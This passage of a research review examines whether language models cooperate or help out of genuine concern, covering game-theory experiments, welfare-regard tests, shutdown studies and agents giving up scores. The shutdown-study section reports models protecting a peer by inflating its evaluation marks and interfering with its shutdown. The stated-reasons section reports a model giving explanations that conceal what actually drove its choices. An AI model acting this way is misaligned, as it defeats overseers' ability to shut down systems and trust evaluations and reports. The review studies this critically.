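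Newer models rarely cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its decisions were to its partner's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent but never at 100 percent.

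A model can have a selfish reason to cooperate with a similar partner, even if its cooperation looks like loyalty. Suppose it believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 3s on average, since the model gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if not. Defecting earns 1 in either case. Cooperating is therefore better if s is above one third, even for a model that gives its partner's payoff no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's. Several models reasoned in much this way, and their written reasoning regularly mentioned maximizing their own payoff but seldom mentioned the two players' joint welfare.

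Other recent results suggest that reasoning makes models more responsive to the game rather than less cooperative in every case. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, tended to give their partner's strategy more weight than non-reasoning models. When cooperating was also the best selfish choice, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the non-reasoning models sometimes didn't.

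### Contributions that help nobody

A model that contributes when nobody can benefit is probably not acting out of concern for the group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) built this test into a game played by six copies of the same model. Each copy starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below its target of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. Contributions are never returned, so when p is zero, each one lowers the contributor's payoff and helps nobody.

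The ordinary prompt told the players that the group "must" reach the target. A second version used neutral wording. A third kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered to it. The table shows the average contribution per player when there was no risk of disaster.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral wording | Selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
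| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed at least 18 units each, which was close to or well above an equal share of the target. Obeying the word "must" can't fully explain this, because they contributed nearly as much without it. More likely, they had learned to contribute an equal share whenever a group has a target, which looks like habit in the terms used for trained agents.

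Contributions from three of these models fell sharply once the prompt stated a selfish goal, but this doesn't show that the models are selfish by nature either, because most of them were following the prompt. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a prompt that stated a goal of benefiting the group, so they can't separate the effect of having a clear goal from the effect of having a selfish one.

### Regard for other models

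Few situations in which language models work together resemble these games. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied more realistic tasks in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible subject of welfare, for its own sake rather than for its usefulness to others. This is close to what this report calls a prosocial motive. They take no position on whether language models have welfare.

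The experiments tested five models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each of seven environments, one model could help or protect another, called the recipient.

| Environment | Situation | What counts as welfare regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives hostile comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker (three versions) | Another agent needs scarce resources, such as time on a server | Giving some up |
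| Peer | An agent on a message channel is struggling with a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that could be bad for the model studied | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections |
| Monitor | One agent uses harsh language toward another | Intervening |

Averaged across the environments, Claude met the criteria 38 percent of the time and the other models between 27 and 32 percent. Results varied widely between environments. Grok almost never comforted anyone, but was the most willing to give up its place in the server queue. In that environment, the model had just enough server time to finish its own work before a deadline, so giving some up put that work at risk. This is the closest of these tests to a measure of behavioral altruism, and the model with the kindest manner overall did not rank first on it.

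Cassel and colleagues then varied how many other conversations Claude, acting as a monitor, would leave unreviewed if it intervened. Claude always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as it rose toward 200. This result covers only the three of six conversations in which the number affected Claude's decision. Intervening also took away only from Claude's own other work, so the test measured how Claude set priorities rather than what it would sacrifice for another agent.

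In a version of the peer environment, Claude had to choose between its own task and helping a peer. It kept working on its task when the peer's message expressed no distress or moderate distress, and nearly always helped when the distress was high. Real concern would produce this pattern, but so would imitation of human writing, in which people also respond to cries for help.

The recipient's identity also affected how the models behaved. Claude showed regard for models of its own family 48 percent of the time and for others 36 percent of the time. Gemini also favored its own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. To find the cause of Claude's preference, the researchers sometimes mislabeled recipients. In one of the resource-sharing environments, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but to Claude labeled as GPT-5.5 only 15 percent of the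 time. The label clearly affected Claude's choices, but the researchers detected no effect from the recipient's actual model.

The role in the prompt had an even larger effect. In another resource-sharing environment, Claude nearly always gave when the prompt made it responsible for dividing capacity among all the agents, and almost never when it was responsible for its own service. Claude, GPT and Gemini were also more supportive toward a subagent they managed (43 percent) than toward a peer (14 percent). Managers are expected to look after their staff, so these models may have been acting out a role.

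Cassel and colleagues therefore claim to measure only "apparent" welfare regard. Sharing might serve a larger goal, and adding protections to an experiment might reflect an aversion to anything that resembles harm. Comforting words could come from human norms or general training in helpfulness. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, which might have helped them choose between these explanations.

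The earlier test that removes the benefit to the recipient would be easy to adapt. Researchers could leave the distressed message on the channel and add a notice that its sender has stopped running and nobody will read a reply. A model that still wrote comforting replies would be responding to the message, not trying to help its sender. If the model stopped writing them, the researchers would have to rule out that it had simply taken the notice as a hint not to answer.

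### Are stated reasons evidence of a motive?

Unlike the agents in Cleanup, language models can state their reasons, either in the reasoning they write before an answer or in the answer itself. If these statements were reliable, experimenters could learn a model's motive by reading them.

The experiment with false labels shows how a model's stated reasons can mislead. When Claude shared with a recipient labeled as Claude, it described its choice as maximizing efficiency in 76 percent of sessions. When the recipient had another label, it said it kept the resources because it needed to focus on its own task in 87 percent of sessions. It rated the capabilities of the two models about equally, so a belief that Claude recipients would make better use of the resources doesn't seem to explain the difference. Across all environments with a Claude recipient, it acknowledged being influenced by the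 recipient's identity in about 10 percent of transcripts and denied it in about 3 percent. In most of the rest it didn't mention identity, although the researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning and may have missed some mentions.

Models may also act protectively without giving a reason. When users asked for an experiment in which a model would repeatedly fail at an impossible task, in about half of cases Grok added a way for the model to quit. It did so whether or not the user mentioned welfare, and hardly ever expressed concern. Claude's stated concern partly followed the user's interests. It expressed concern in 38 percent of cases when the user gave no motive for the experiment, and in 98 percent when the user claimed to work on AI welfare.

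Huynh and colleagues found a different gap, between models' answers about the game and how they played it. They asked models separately whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more on average. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Evidently, a model that can identify which choice earns more doesn't always make that choice, though a very cautious player could also contribute similar amounts at both risk levels.

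A model's stated reasons are more credible when they correctly predict its behavior under new conditions. In the similarity experiments, models that wrote about their partner making the same choice also cooperated more as the stated similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner's decision as independent of its own, and it defected at every level of similarity. If Claude gives a reason for only one label when everything else is the same, that reason fails this test.

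### Models that protect other models

Dickerson was commenting on a study that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz released in April 2026. They gave models ordinary tasks, such as evaluating another model's work, where doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. According to the summary by Cassel and colleagues, all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to, for example by inflating its marks or interfering with the shutdown. The researchers called this "peer-preservation".

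Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, objected that the study anthropomorphized the models and said it was sounder to view them as "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, answered that the team was "describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive", as Axios reported. The answer is fair for the experiment itself, since one can observe whether a model is protected from shutdown. But people who repeat a name for an outcome can easily turn it into a claim about motive, as happened with "guilt", the name given to the inequity penalty.

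One possible explanation is that the models were following instructions. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped trying to preserve themselves once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of completing a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that her team's prompts contained no such language. That removes one source of the behavior, but the models could still have inferred from the scenario what they were supposed to do. Some critics also suspect that the models recognized the situation as a simulation.

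An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main effect and found that models protected a peer more if a record described it as a good collaborator. This resembles reciprocity, but the models' only evidence of the collaboration was a written summary. The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI.

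This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. It fits imitation well, because human writing contains many stories about people covering for a colleague and far fewer about programs covering for each other. A general reluctance to cause harm would produce the same result. The replication also found that more reasoning increased one form of protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning reduces cooperation therefore doesn't extend to every kind of helping.

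### Giving up a score for the group

Several reports in 2026, including i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together*, described agents that gave up their own chance of a good score to help the rest of a large group.

Whether this was a sacrifice depends on what the agents stood to lose. A commenter on King's *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* (2026) suggested that the agents already expected to fail, so they gave up little by helping. King had argued that even a selfish agent would benefit from committing in advance to a scheme in which a few members lose so that many gain. Another commenter replied that common reinforcement learning methods don't produce agents that keep such commitments, and King largely dropped the argument.

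Two other explanations come from a forum discussion and remain hypotheses. The first is that developers trained the agents on a shared reward, and the agents kept the resulting behavior when they were scored individually. Suppose five agents each have a 20 percent chance of solving a problem, and every agent is rewarded for the total number of solutions. The expected total is 1. If one agent gives up its own attempt and this doubles the other four agents' chances to 40 percent, the expected total rises to 1.6, so training reinforces giving up the attempt. An agent that did the same in a later test with individual scores would lose its 20 percent chance and gain nothing, because it would be repeating what had worked in training.

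The second explanation is compliance. An agent that works under a coordinator can contribute to a good result by following instructions it finds in its surroundings, without understanding how its part fits into the whole. It may then also follow requests from other agents, including requests to give up its own score. Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin suggested a related explanation for the reports, that models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated pressure.

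Both hypotheses depend on details of training that outsiders don't know. The closest available experiment is *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fill every position in organizations of up to nine agents. All the agents received the same credit for the group's result. They offered one another more help as training went on, as the first hypothesis would predict. But their cooperation in separate collective-action games varied with incentives and enforcement, and did not rise uniformly. The study also had no comparison model trained in the same environments on individual rewards, so the increase in help may have had another cause.

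The same project provides some evidence about compliance. In a simulated test, the trained agents refused throughout training to join a cyberattack, even though other agents kept pressing them. So pressure alone did not make them do something harmful, but they might still have agreed to a harmless request that affected only their own score.

If agents sacrifice their scores because of shared reward, their sacrifices should depend on their own estimates of how much the group will gain, whereas sacrifices made out of compliance should depend on instructions and pressure. Experimenters could vary these influences separately by giving an agent private information about the likely benefit and scripting the messages from its peers.

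| | Peers urge the agent to sacrifice its score | Peers don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefit to the group | Both predict sacrifice | Only shared reward predicts sacrifice |
| No benefit to the group | Only compliance predicts sacrifice | Neither predicts sacrifice |

The agent would need a real chance of succeeding on its own, and would need to know this. The peers' messages should also contain no claims about the benefit, because an agent that cares only about the group's result might take an urgent request as a sign that the others know something it doesn't.
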